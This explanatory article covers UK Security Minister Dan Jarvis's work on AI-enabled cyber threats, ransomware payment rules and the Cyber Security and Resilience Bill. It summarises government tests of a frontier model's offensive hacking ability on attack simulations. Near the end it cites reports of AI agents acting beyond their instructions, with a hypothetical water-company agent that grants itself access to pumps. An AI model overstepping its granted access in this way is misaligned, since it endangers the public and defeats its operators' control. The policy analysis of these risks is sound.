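# Dan Jarvis, UK Security Minister, on AI-enabled cyber threats and national resilience

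## The Security Minister's job and the 2026 CYBERUK speech on AI

Dan Jarvis, a British Labour politician and former army officer, is the UK's Security Minister. He is a minister of state whose work covers terrorism, organised crime, cyber crime and state threats, which are hostile acts by foreign governments that fall short of war. Born in Nottingham in 1972, he joined the Parachute Regiment in 1997 and served in Kosovo, Northern Ireland, Iraq and Afghanistan, rising to major. He left the army in March 2011 to stand in a by-election in Barnsley, which he won, and he has been an MP since. From 2018 to 2022 he was also mayor of the Sheffield City Region, now called South Yorkshire.

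Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, made Jarvis shadow security minister in September 2023. Jarvis became Security Minister on 6 July 2024, after Labour won the general election. On 6 September 2025 Starmer also made him a minister in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, so that a single minister would deal with national security there and in the Home Office. Jarvis became Defence Secretary on 11 June 2026, after John Healey resigned in a dispute with Starmer over military spending, and Angela Eagle took over as Security Minister. Starmer resigned that summer. The new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave Defence to Wes Streeting and returned Jarvis to his old post on 21 July. Jarvis was therefore out of the post for part of the summer in which the government was due to act on the main promises he had made about AI in April.

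### Who decides what

Several ministers share responsibility for AI and cyber security, and Jarvis holds a smaller part of it than his title suggests. The UK government's *Minister of State (Security Minister)* page lists thirteen Home Office duties, including state threats, "cyber security and crime" and oversight of the National Crime Agency, which pursues organised criminals. It lists one Cabinet Office duty, coordinating national security policy. The Cabinet Office list for 2025–26, on the government's *Minister of State* page, was longer and included cyber security, resilience and civil emergencies.

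Jarvis does not have the final say on national security. In December 2025, he told Parliament in a written answer, *National Security* (Jarvis, 2025), that the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister had overall responsibility for it. The Home Secretary oversees the Security Service (MI5), according to the UK government's *Secretary of State for the Home Department* page. Jarvis's own decisions are mostly about law and policy aimed at the attackers, such as Home Office legislation against ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment.

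Another department is responsible for the cyber security rules that companies must follow. When Jarvis spoke at CYBERUK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran both cyber policy and AI policy. It had also run the government's own cyber security since June 2025, when Starmer moved that work out of the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government*, 2025). Burnham abolished the department in July 2026. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, went to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet). Cyber policy went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, where Baroness Lloyd is the minister. According to The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026), this was the first time a government had separated AI security from the cyber brief,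 and people in the industry warned that it threw away the old department's main strength.

Kanishka Narayan is the AI minister. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) notice gives Narayan, but not Jarvis, the right to attend Cabinet. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on cyber security and helps handle serious attacks. A speech by Jarvis on AI and cyber attack therefore overlaps with the work of at least two other ministers and two expert bodies, who are now responsible for delivering some of what he promised in April 2026.

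### The speech of 22 April 2026

CYBERUK is a large annual conference on cyber security, held in Glasgow in 2026. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, began with the city's engineers and surgeons, who he said built systems that prevented harm. He recalled that the threats he trained for as an officer cadet were physical, and that an enemy had to cross water to reach Britain. Now, he said, criminals and hostile states attack through computers. He cited the more than 200 nationally significant incidents that the NCSC had handled the year before, and compared the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to a mass raid on car showrooms. He concluded that the cyber security of British business is a matter of national security.

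Jarvis said in the speech that AI is "lowering the barrier to entry", so that people with less skill can mount an attack, that it is automating attacks, and that it is finding flaws in critical systems faster than any human team can patch them. The third claim is the most important to his argument. A flaw remains a risk until the software's maker has learned of it and written a patch to repair it, and every user has installed that patch. Each step takes human time, and an attacker needs only one flaw that has not been fully patched. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws but repairs remain as slow as before, the number of usable flaws grows. Jarvis said, "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy."

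His evidence was Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had announced two weeks earlier and held back from general release. Jarvis said that in testing it had autonomously found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. Experts and automated tools had missed some of them for over two decades.

Jarvis then said that the defensive tools AI companies were already selling were "highly valuable" for the wider economy. But he said "off-the-shelf vendor solutions" would not be enough to protect critical national infrastructure, the systems the country cannot do without, such as energy, water and hospitals. He did not explain why. Judging by the rest of the speech, the reason may be that the government holds classified intelligence that no vendor has, while industry has the engineers and speed that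 government lacks, so neither could build an adequate product alone. That is plausible, but it is as much an argument for sharing intelligence with suppliers as for building something new.

Jarvis asked the companies that make frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, to "co-develop AI for national cyber defence" with the government. The aim was a system that would find and fix flaws in the most critical networks on its own, faster and on a larger scale than people can. He called this a "generational endeavour" and said the groundwork had begun and a formal agenda would come "in due course". He named no budget for it. The £90 million he announced in the same speech was for cyber resilience, including help for smaller firms, and the UK government press release says it will run through existing schemes.

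### How the account changed

Seven months earlier, Jarvis had hardly mentioned AI when he spoke about cyber attacks. In *Empowering the next generation of cyber experts*, from September 2025, he described AI only as a help. He told students at Sheffield Hallam University that they had AI tools to study with, and praised a university project that used AI to detect phishing, the fake messages and websites that trick people into giving away passwords or money. In *International Security Expo 2025*, a speech published on 1 October, Jarvis (2025) listed AI among the fields in which British security firms were innovating and could apply for public money. Two weeks later he launched the NCSC's annual review, with its doubled count of serious incidents. In *Minister calls on business leaders to act now against cyber risks*, Jarvis (2025) spoke of "tomorrow's technological threats" but did not mention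 AI.

Jarvis first presented AI as a danger in his December speech, *Keynote address to FT Cyber Resilience Summit 2025* (Jarvis, 2025), which described a fraud on the engineering firm Arup. Criminals invited an employee to a video meeting in which every other participant, including the finance chief, was an AI-generated copy, and persuaded the employee to make 15 transfers totalling $25 million. Patching would not have prevented the loss, because the AI deceived a person and the software on the employee's computer worked as it should.

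The April speech was therefore a change of view. Jarvis never described AI as a means of breaking into systems in the four earlier speeches. In December he looked to human researchers to find unknown vulnerabilities, and said the government was considering a legal defence so that they could do so without fear of prosecution. By April he was talking about AI that could find them, and he wanted the state to have its own. The timing suggests that Mythos prompted the change, since Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and Jarvis and the technology secretary wrote an open letter to businesses about AI the following week.

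Other parts of Jarvis's message did not change. He told all his business audiences that government could not protect them by itself, and he used the image of the raided car showrooms in almost the same words in December and April.

### Testing the claims

Jarvis's account of Mythos is close to what Anthropic published. Anthropic reported that it had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser and in other important software. Jarvis placed the thousands "across major operating systems", which leaves out the browsers and other software. Anthropic wrote that many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old and that the oldest, in the operating system OpenBSD, had lasted 27 years, so "over two decades" fits the oldest flaw better than the typical one. The word "autonomously" also needs qualifying,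 because the model did this work when a user directed it to. For comparison, Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Outsiders could not check the total because Anthropic withheld the details. It said in its technical post that it did so because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. That figure is the best support for Jarvis's claim about patching, because it shows that one company had found flaws in weeks that the makers had barely begun to repair. But it dates from very early, before most makers could have had much time to respond.

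The figure is Anthropic's claim about its own product, and some people thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If that is right, it counts against treating Mythos as unique, but it would do little to reassure a minister worried about attackers, because two companies would then have had such a model.

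External tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured whether Mythos could carry out attacks, rather than how many zero-days it could find. In expert-level exercises, where a model has to break into a prepared target and retrieve hidden text, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. AISI noted that no model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. It also ran Mythos on a "cyber range", a simulated network where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to do this. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that the first version of Mythos finished in 3 out of 10 attempts and a later version in 6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the later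 version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 out of 10 attempts.

However, AISI found that Mythos could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-protected networks, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that April. Operators of critical infrastructure could take some comfort from that when Jarvis spoke.

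That finding applied to the first version, and in May AISI published better results for the later one. The Decoder reported that the newest models had departed so sharply from earlier trends that forecasting was becoming unreliable. These reports support Jarvis's warning about the pace of change, although success in a simulation does not prove that a model could defeat a well-protected network.

None of these tests shows how attackers use AI in practice. The UK government said in its press release for the speech that hostile states and criminals were increasingly using automated AI systems to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It didn't say how many attacks had involved AI, or give an example of one that had used a zero-day found by AI.

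Jarvis's first two claims therefore rest largely on the government's word, and the third on Anthropic's testing. For most businesses, the useful part of the CYBERUK speech was the passage on basic cyber hygiene, which Jarvis called "the absolute minimum". Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*, which covered the speech, similarly said that companies are at risk mainly because they leave systems out of date or lack safeguards such as a second login step. The case for a special national capability rests on the danger that more able attackers, above all hostile states, will get hold of models like Mythos.

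### What followed the invitation

The clearest result so far comes from a programme inside government. On 12 October 2026, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the Government Cyber Unit had tested frontier AI on real security problems in the public sector. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, where programmers keep source code, across 18 departments. They had also helped organisations detect advanced threats. Narayan announced an "urgent extension", with work continuing on the systems at highest risk.

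The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls the vulnerabilities "potential", and neither document says how many were serious or how many an ordinary scanning tool would have caught. Still, the pilots used AI to repair vulnerabilities as well as to find them, as Jarvis had said was needed.

They fall short of what he described in two ways. They cover government departments' code, whereas much of the infrastructure he was worried about belongs to private companies. And Narayan presented them as a step "towards a broader UK Government capability", which implies that the broader capability doesn't exist yet. The statement names no company as a partner in building the capability and sets out no formal agenda of the kind Jarvis had promised. That leaves Jarvis to explain the government's approach to cyber security in the age of AI in the National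 Cyber Action Plan, which the government had promised for the summer but was still "upcoming" in October.

A national defence built with a handful of AI companies would also depend on them, and the most advanced are American. Jarvis did not discuss this in his April speech, in which he welcomed the expansion of Anthropic and OpenAI in Britain and asked such companies to help protect the state. Narayan's statement shows the dependence. It describes weeks of work with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release. Britain had to negotiate to test these models, and would presumably have to negotiate to keep one running inside its power grid. Co-developing a system would not remove that problem if someone else owned the model at its centre.

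Critics of Britain's reliance on foreign technology have made the broader case about cloud computing. They worry about the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Computer Weekly reported that Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that his department had made no central assessment of what the act meant for UK government data. The government has a £500 million Sovereign AI fund to support British companies. On AI itself, Narayan has offered a partial answer, saying that the country has AISI because it "cannot rely solely" on the developers to assess and manage the risks, but this does not address who supplies the models.

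At CYBERUK in April, Jarvis focused on the danger of an enemy using AI as a powerful tool. Narayan's October statement also covers incidents where AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, "act beyond their instructions". He said officials are working with the NCSC and AISI on how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. Jarvis had asked the companies to come and build, but Narayan told them not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

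Jarvis briefly returned to AI on 10 November 2026, at a London event held by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, the watchdog for state surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, then approaching its tenth anniversary, governs when police and intelligence agencies may intercept messages, get into devices and collect communications data, the record of who contacted whom and when. According to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026), Jarvis defended these powers as necessary for public safety and said that the legal framework needed continued review as AI and other technologies change. He added that privacy and democratic freedoms require safeguards. The report mentions no particular amendment and does not specify whether he meant AI used by suspects or by the agencies monitoring them.

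## The 2025 attacks on British companies and the ransom payment ban

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover was the costliest in a series of attacks on well-known British companies in 2025, which began in April with the retailer Marks & Spencer. Archie Norman, the retailer's chairman, told a Commons committee on 8 July that the intruders got in on 17 April by impersonating someone with legitimate access, and that the deception also involved an outside supplier. They then used ransomware. The company took no online orders from 25 April to 10 June, some food shelves stood empty, and the intruders stole customers' personal data. Marks & Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance. Jarvis gave the estimate as at least £300 million in a letter to MPs, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Minister for Security relating to the Government's response*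 (2025).

The Co-op, which runs food shops and funeral homes, came under attack within days. Here too the intruders posed as an employee and had an account reset. The Co-op kept its shops open, though with gaps on the shelves, by shutting down parts of its network before the intruders could deploy ransomware. They still copied the personal details of all 6.5 million members. The Co-op later estimated that the attack had cut its sales by £206 million and its half-year profit by £80 million. In July the National Crime Agency arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on the two retailers and an attempt on the department store Harrods.

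Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems at the start of September and built no cars for about five weeks, restarting in stages from 8 October. It has not publicly explained how the attackers got in. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that grades cyber incidents for the insurance industry, used modelling to estimate that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, mostly in lost production at the company and its suppliers. The company's accounts show £196 million in exceptional costs for the quarter. Jarvis told the FT summit in December 2025 that the Bank of England believed the attack had helped to shrink the economy in September.

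In late September, Peter Kyle, then Business Secretary, announced the government's main help for Jaguar Land Rover, a guarantee on a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion. The taxpayer would repay the bank if the company failed to. The guarantee was meant to keep cash flowing to suppliers, many of them small firms with no other large customer. In October, Jarvis cited the government's work on Jaguar Land Rover as proof that it took support for business seriously, while repeating his usual warning that companies could not rely on government alone. A company large enough to threaten a regional economy might reasonably conclude from the guarantee that it could.

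No public evidence shows that AI played a part in any of the three attacks. At the two retailers, the known method of entry was one person deceiving another. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), which Jarvis signed that January, contains one sentence predicting that AI and quantum computing would make ransomware more dangerous. Jarvis raised AI as a danger in a speech eleven months later.

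### Company boards and the criminal law

Jarvis responded to the attacks mainly by addressing company directors. At the launch of the NCSC's annual review on 14 October 2025, he complained that firms left cyber security to middle managers until a crisis came. That day he, three Cabinet ministers and the heads of the NCSC and the National Crime Agency had written to the chief executives of the FTSE 350, Britain's largest listed companies. He cited Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. A ransomware attack in 2024 cost it an estimated £32 million, compared with a profit of £4.3 million the year before.

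The NCSC handled 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the year to August 2025. The count includes only incidents that reached the NCSC, so part of the rise may come from victims asking for help more readily. Most cyber attacks are not ransomware. In a 2024 government survey that the Home Office cites, half of businesses reported an attack of some kind, and only 6% of those had found ransomware aimed at their devices.

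In both autumn speeches, Jarvis described the attackers as ordinary criminals who happened to use computers, but police can seldom treat them that way. The Home Office believes that most ransomware gangs work from Russia and other countries that do not cooperate with British police, and in its assessment, it warns victims not to expect many arrests in the UK. The suspects in the retail cases and in an attack on Transport for London were partial exceptions. Jarvis told the Commons that the National Crime Agency had arrested and charged people over the Transport for London attack, according to Westminster Brief.

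The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation, even with good intentions. A researcher who probes a company's website for flaws in order to report them therefore risks prosecution. The statutory defence that Jarvis raised at the FT summit would protect such researchers if they followed certain safeguards. He did not say what the safeguards would be, but they matter a good deal because a criminal caught breaking into a system could also claim to be testing its security.

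### The three ransomware proposals

The Home Office held a consultation on ransomware from 14 January to 8 April 2025, closing it nine days before the intruders entered Marks & Spencer. Its *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) contained three measures.

One proposal was a ban on ransom payments by all public bodies, including councils, schools and the NHS, and by regulated owners and operators of critical national infrastructure. Central government departments already had a policy of not paying. Another proposal, the "payment prevention regime", covered everyone else. Victims who wanted to pay would have to tell the government first. Officials would advise them and check whether the money might go to terrorists or to criminals under sanctions, in which case they could block the payment. Officials would never approve a payment, but if they found no reason to block it, the victim would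 decide whether to pay.

The last measure was compulsory reporting of attacks, whether or not the victim meant to pay. Victims would have to submit an initial report within 72 hours, covering any ransom demand and whether they could recover unaided. A fuller report, including how the attackers got in, would follow within 28 days. Officials wanted these reports because they lack reliable information about ransomware attacks. The options assessment describes ransomware incidents as "continuing an upward trend", but its table shows that reports to the data protection regulator fell from 895 in the first nine months of 2023 to 600 in the same months of 2024. The fall may reflect fewer attacks or less reporting.

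The consultation drew 273 responses, of which 233 answered the survey questions. According to the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), 72% supported the payment ban and 23% opposed it. Among respondents from the sectors the ban would cover, 82% supported it. Compulsory reporting for everyone had 63% support. Respondents split almost evenly on the payment prevention regime, with 47% for its most popular version and 44% against. Only 36% of organisations backed it.

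When the response came out on 22 July, Jarvis (2025) told Parliament in a written statement that there was "clear support from the public" for continuing to develop the measures. That is a fair description of the support for the ban and for reporting, but a generous one for the rule on notice before payment. The respondents were also self-selected, and the Home Office cautioned that they did not represent the general population.

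### The version of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would go ahead with the ban and a narrower reporting duty. Neither the announcement nor Jarvis's statement to Parliament mentioned the payment prevention regime, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). Victims outside the ban will instead have to notify the government within 24 hours of paying, as CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure* reports. Only medium and large organisations, as defined in company law, will have to report attacks.

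Suppose criminals lock the systems of a hospital trust and a large clothing chain, and both discover it at nine on a Monday morning. Both must report the attack by nine on Thursday and again after 28 days, assuming the size test, which comes from company law, also covers the trust. The trust may not pay the ransom, even if the criminals had locked nothing and only threatened to publish stolen patient records. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites BBC reporting that the ban also covers extortion over data alone. The trust would have to rebuild its systems from backups and send patients elsewhere, and it would face penalties, including fines, if it paid.

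The clothing chain can pay the ransom, but it must tell the government within 24 hours of doing so. Under the 2025 proposal, it would have had to declare its intention to pay and wait for a response, and the Home Office had not said how long that might take. Dropping this requirement spares a company whose tills are down from further delay. It also removes officials' only chance to dissuade the company from paying or to block a payment to a gang under sanctions. Payments to sanctioned gangs remain illegal, but the government will now learn of them after the money has gone.

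Exempting small firms from reporting is harder to reconcile with Jarvis's statement at the 2025 FT summit that he was "equally concerned" about the high volume of attacks on small businesses. The government will encourage those firms to report voluntarily. Just over 300 businesses did so in the past year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026).

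Jaguar Land Rover would probably have been free to pay a ransom under these rules. It is less clear whether the two retailers would have been, because food is one of the 13 sectors the government counts as critical national infrastructure. The government plans to tell operators privately if the ban covers them and will not publish a list.

### Would a ban remove the incentive?

A ransomware gang's expected profit is the ransom multiplied by the chance that the victim pays, minus the cost of the attack. If victims obey a ban, that chance falls close to zero, so a rational gang should leave hospitals alone. The Home Office supports this argument with data from LockBit, a Russian-based ransomware group whose systems the National Crime Agency took over in 2024. It says the data confirmed that criminals have little interest in attacks that bring no payment.

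The argument assumes that gangs choose their victims, but the Home Office's own assessment casts doubt on that. It rates the risk that a ban would drive criminals towards firms it doesn't cover as low, "due to the opportunistic nature of ransomware attacks". But if gangs attack whoever has weak security, they will go on attacking hospitals too, at least at first, so the ban would be a weak deterrent. Keeping the list of infrastructure operators secret makes deterrence harder still, and a government spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay.

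One reply, which the Home Office does not make explicitly, is that gangs usually look around a network before they lock it and tailor their demands to the victim. According to the assessment, some take account of the fines a victim might face for losing data. A gang inside a hospital's network could therefore decide that locking the systems is not worthwhile. But it could still sell the patient records. If it left, it would have reason to target a victim that can pay, so the displacement that the Home Office plays down would return.

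To work, the ban would also have to hurt gangs that earn most of their money outside Britain. In early 2025, the defence think tank RUSI held a workshop of 38 people, mostly from industry. Zorz reports that some of them pointed out that Britain probably accounts for only a single-digit percentage of ransomware victims worldwide. The ban would have a larger effect if other countries followed, and Jarvis said in December 2025 that the government was talking to allies interested in a similar ban.

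### The objections and the evidence from abroad

The most serious objection to the ban is that a hospital or power company may have no other quick way to restore its service. According to the ministerial statement *Cyber Security and Resilience* (UK Parliament, 2025), the attack on Synnovis forced two London hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, and contributed to a patient's death. But paying does not guarantee recovery. The National Crime Agency found data on LockBit's systems from victims who had paid to have it deleted. Industry research from 2023, cited by the Home Office, put the average cost of an attack at $5.06 million for firms that paid and $5.17 million for those that refused, excluding the ransom. Paying therefore looks like a poor bargain for a typical company, but these averages are of little use in judging whether an intensive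 care ward should pay.

Respondents to the consultation were divided on exceptions, with 43% in favour and 40% against. Jarvis seemed to favour them in December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* (2025) reported that he called the ban his "personal priority" but said he was looking carefully at national security exemptions, because he did not want managers to face an "invidious choice" between closing a hospital and going to jail. A year later the Cabinet Office announced an "outright ban" for infrastructure operators and mentioned no exemptions. An exemption for emergencies would protect patients, but it would also show gangs which services to disrupt most severely.

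The ban might also leave out suppliers such as Synnovis, a joint venture between the NHS and a private company. In 2025 the government had not decided whether to include suppliers. Of those who answered the consultation, 62% wanted them included. If they are left out, criminals could still extort money by attacking a laboratory that a hospital depends on.

Others fear that victims will pay in secret. The Home Office replied that reputable cryptocurrency brokers would refuse to handle an unlawful payment, and it promised them guidance. That would stop cautious victims, but desperate ones could find a less reputable broker and would then have a strong reason not to report the attack. The Home Office has also conceded that it may be unable to measure any fall in payments, because it doesn't know how many victims pay now. Starting compulsory reporting a year or so before the ban would give it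 a baseline.

Two American states already have narrower versions of the ban, which the Cabinet Office calls the "first of its kind". North Carolina's covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions, according to StateScoop. A North Carolina official argued in The Record's *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments* that the law discourages attackers and lets staff concentrate on recovery because nobody has to debate whether to pay. People who study ransomware told Government Technology that such laws would not reduce attacks. Neither side offered figures comparing attacks before and after the bans, so it is unclear whether they deter criminals.

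### Where the law stands

None of these measures is in force. Jarvis said in December 2025 that the government would legislate "when parliamentary time allows". It now intends to use the National Security Bill, which it announced in the King's Speech but had not introduced by 3 December 2026. In October 2025, according to Westminster Brief, an MP proposed a reporting law to the Commons that would fine companies for failing to report an attack within 72 hours, or a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it. The government's new plan is closer to that proposal than to its own earlier one, because it too requires notice only after payment.

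Jarvis is due to publish further details in the National Cyber Action Plan in the week of 7 December. He had earlier told the Commons that the government would launch the plan at CYBERUK in the spring. The Cabinet Office has said that £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses will support the ban, apparently the same money that Jarvis announced in Glasgow in April. It also said that the Budget set aside £60 million for the AI defences he called for there, in the form of a national "Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents.

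## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the voluntary pledge

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill has almost finished its passage through Parliament, unlike the bill meant to carry the ransom payment ban. It amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the only British cyber security rules that apply across several sectors. These require operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to protect their systems and report serious incidents. They also put lighter duties on online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services.

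### What the Bill changes

The Bill adds four groups to the rules, including data centres above a certain size and "load controllers", companies that manage the flow of electricity to smart appliances such as car chargers and heating systems. Both would count as essential services. The threshold for load controllers is 300 megawatts, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. An intruder who could switch that much demand on or off at once might destabilise the grid.

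The bill also covers large and medium managed service providers, which run IT for other organisations, for example by giving remote support or monitoring for cyber threats. Westminster Brief reports that the government told peers in July 2026 that these providers have deep access to their customers' systems, which makes them an attractive way in for attackers.

The last group is critical suppliers. A regulator could designate a supplier if an incident there would significantly harm the economy or the country's daily life. The government's examples, according to Travers Smith, are companies that carry out diagnostic tests for the NHS or sell chemicals to water companies. Synnovis fits the description closely, so a regulator could bring it under the Bill even if the ransom ban leaves it out.

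A regulated organisation would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would receive these reports alongside the regulator, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The duty would also cover significant incidents that have compromised a system but not yet disrupted the service. For example, a water company would have to report an intruder in its network even if the water supply was unaffected.

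Unless ministers merge the two sets of deadlines, a hospital trust hit by ransomware would have to send its regulator reports within 24 and 72 hours under the Bill, and send the government reports within 72 hours and 28 days under the ransomware plan.

Data centres, managed service providers and digital services would also have to work out which customers an incident had probably harmed, tell them, and keep them informed. Criminals send fake warnings of this kind. In a survey for the email company Exclaimer, which has a commercial interest in the problem, 46% of 1,000 British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer advises organisations to set up a trusted channel before an incident, Business Quarter reports.

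The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2018 regulations already allow fines of £17 million, so the change matters most to companies with a turnover above £425 million, where 4% exceeds the old limit.

The bill would also let ministers order a regulated company to take particular steps when a cyber threat endangers national security, and let them direct the regulators. They could also bring new sectors under the rules through secondary legislation, which Parliament can reject but cannot normally amend.

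### The companies that stay outside

Retailers, food companies and carmakers are not on the list, so the Bill would not have applied to Marks & Spencer, the Co-op or Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. It might have applied to some of the IT companies that serve them. The intruders at Marks & Spencer used deception involving an outside supplier, which would have had to meet the new standards if it was a medium or large managed service provider. The standards would have helped only if they had made the supplier's staff harder to fool.

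MPs raised the absence of food from the Bill when they debated it in June. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page shows that Narayan wrote to them on 14 July to explain the omission. The government counts food as critical national infrastructure, so the law could forbid a supermarket chain to pay a ransom even though the Bill requires nothing of it before an attack.

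Most of the public sector also falls outside the Bill. Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director in the Government Cyber Unit, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that government and the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee concluded in November 2026 that the Bill would set a useful baseline but "its scope is limited", and urged ministers to widen that scope and give regulators enough money and staff to enforce the Bill.

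There is a reason to leave some companies out of the Bill, since every added sector needs a regulator with enough staff to read its reports and inspect its systems. But the attack on Jaguar Land Rover did more economic damage than most attacks on regulated companies have done, and the Bill's criteria for choosing sectors don't account for such damage. The Bill covers services that the public depends on from day to day, which excludes a carmaker even when thousands of suppliers depend on it.

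### Jarvis's part and the passage through Parliament

Ministers other than Jarvis led the Bill. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, sponsored it, and Ian Murray opened the second reading, the first full debate, on 6 January 2026. Narayan answered MPs' questions in the later Commons stages, and Baroness Lloyd has defended it in the Lords. Jarvis was Defence Secretary when the Commons passed it on 16 June and when peers first debated it on 14 July. Work on the Bill began before Labour took office, and officials had finished the core provisions by 2022, under Rishi Sunak, according to Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*. The reshuffle of September 2025 then delayed the Bill again.

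Jarvis has said repeatedly that boards neglect cyber security until a crisis comes. In September 2026, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Ludford tried to address the same problem by backing amendments to the Bill to make senior executives personally liable in civil law when a company broke the rules with their consent or through their neglect. They pointed to similar duties in finance and in the EU's equivalent law, NIS2. Lord Clement-Jones argued that people on high salaries should carry the responsibility.

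SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports that Lloyd resisted, answering that the Bill already contained large fines and that secondary legislation would require proper board oversight. A fine falls on the company, and so ultimately on its shareholders or customers, whereas personal liability would fall on the people Jarvis has been addressing. But executives who fear being sued may put more effort into keeping records that protect them than into security.

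Peers also worried that the reporting rules would overload regulators with paperwork. Baroness Harding, who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk, wanted longer deadlines so that companies could collect fuller information. The government kept its two-stage reporting process. Its reasoning is fairly strong, because a brief notice within 24 hours lets the NCSC warn other possible victims, and the detail can follow.

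In June, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a "Digital Sovereignty Strategy" on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). On 25 August the government proposed a power to intervene when essential services used vendors connected to hostile states, and perhaps to ban purchases from them. It called the threat "growing and serious" (Woollacott, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, 2026). The power would address suppliers the government distrusts, but it would not reduce dependence on the friendly countries that supply most of Britain's advanced AI.

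Peers defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of whether the law was working and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and Business Quarter reports that peers are due to examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December. The two Houses have not yet agreed a final text, so the Bill is not yet law.

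The duties will not take effect immediately after agreement. Martin reports that enforcement is unlikely before 2028. By then the Bill's main provisions would be six years old, and they predate AI models that can find thousands of software flaws.

### The amendment on AI

On 12 October 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against AI threats. The statement covered both people using AI to attack essential services and "loss of control", where an AI system inside an organisation does something harmful that nobody told it to do. Narayan wanted ways to identify and report near misses, to reduce AI risks that span organisations, and to understand AI incidents well enough to share the lessons.

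Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance, and the agent gives itself access to the pumps. An engineer notices and stops it before anything happens. The company has suffered no outside attack and no interruption, so it might reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. But any other companies using the same agent would want to know. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

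The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stopping them from happening again. The government promised to consult industry and introduce secondary legislation. In the same package, it undertook to limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

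The amendment would therefore have little immediate effect. It would give ministers the power to make rules about AI, but companies would have no new AI duties until ministers had consulted on those rules and put them to Parliament.

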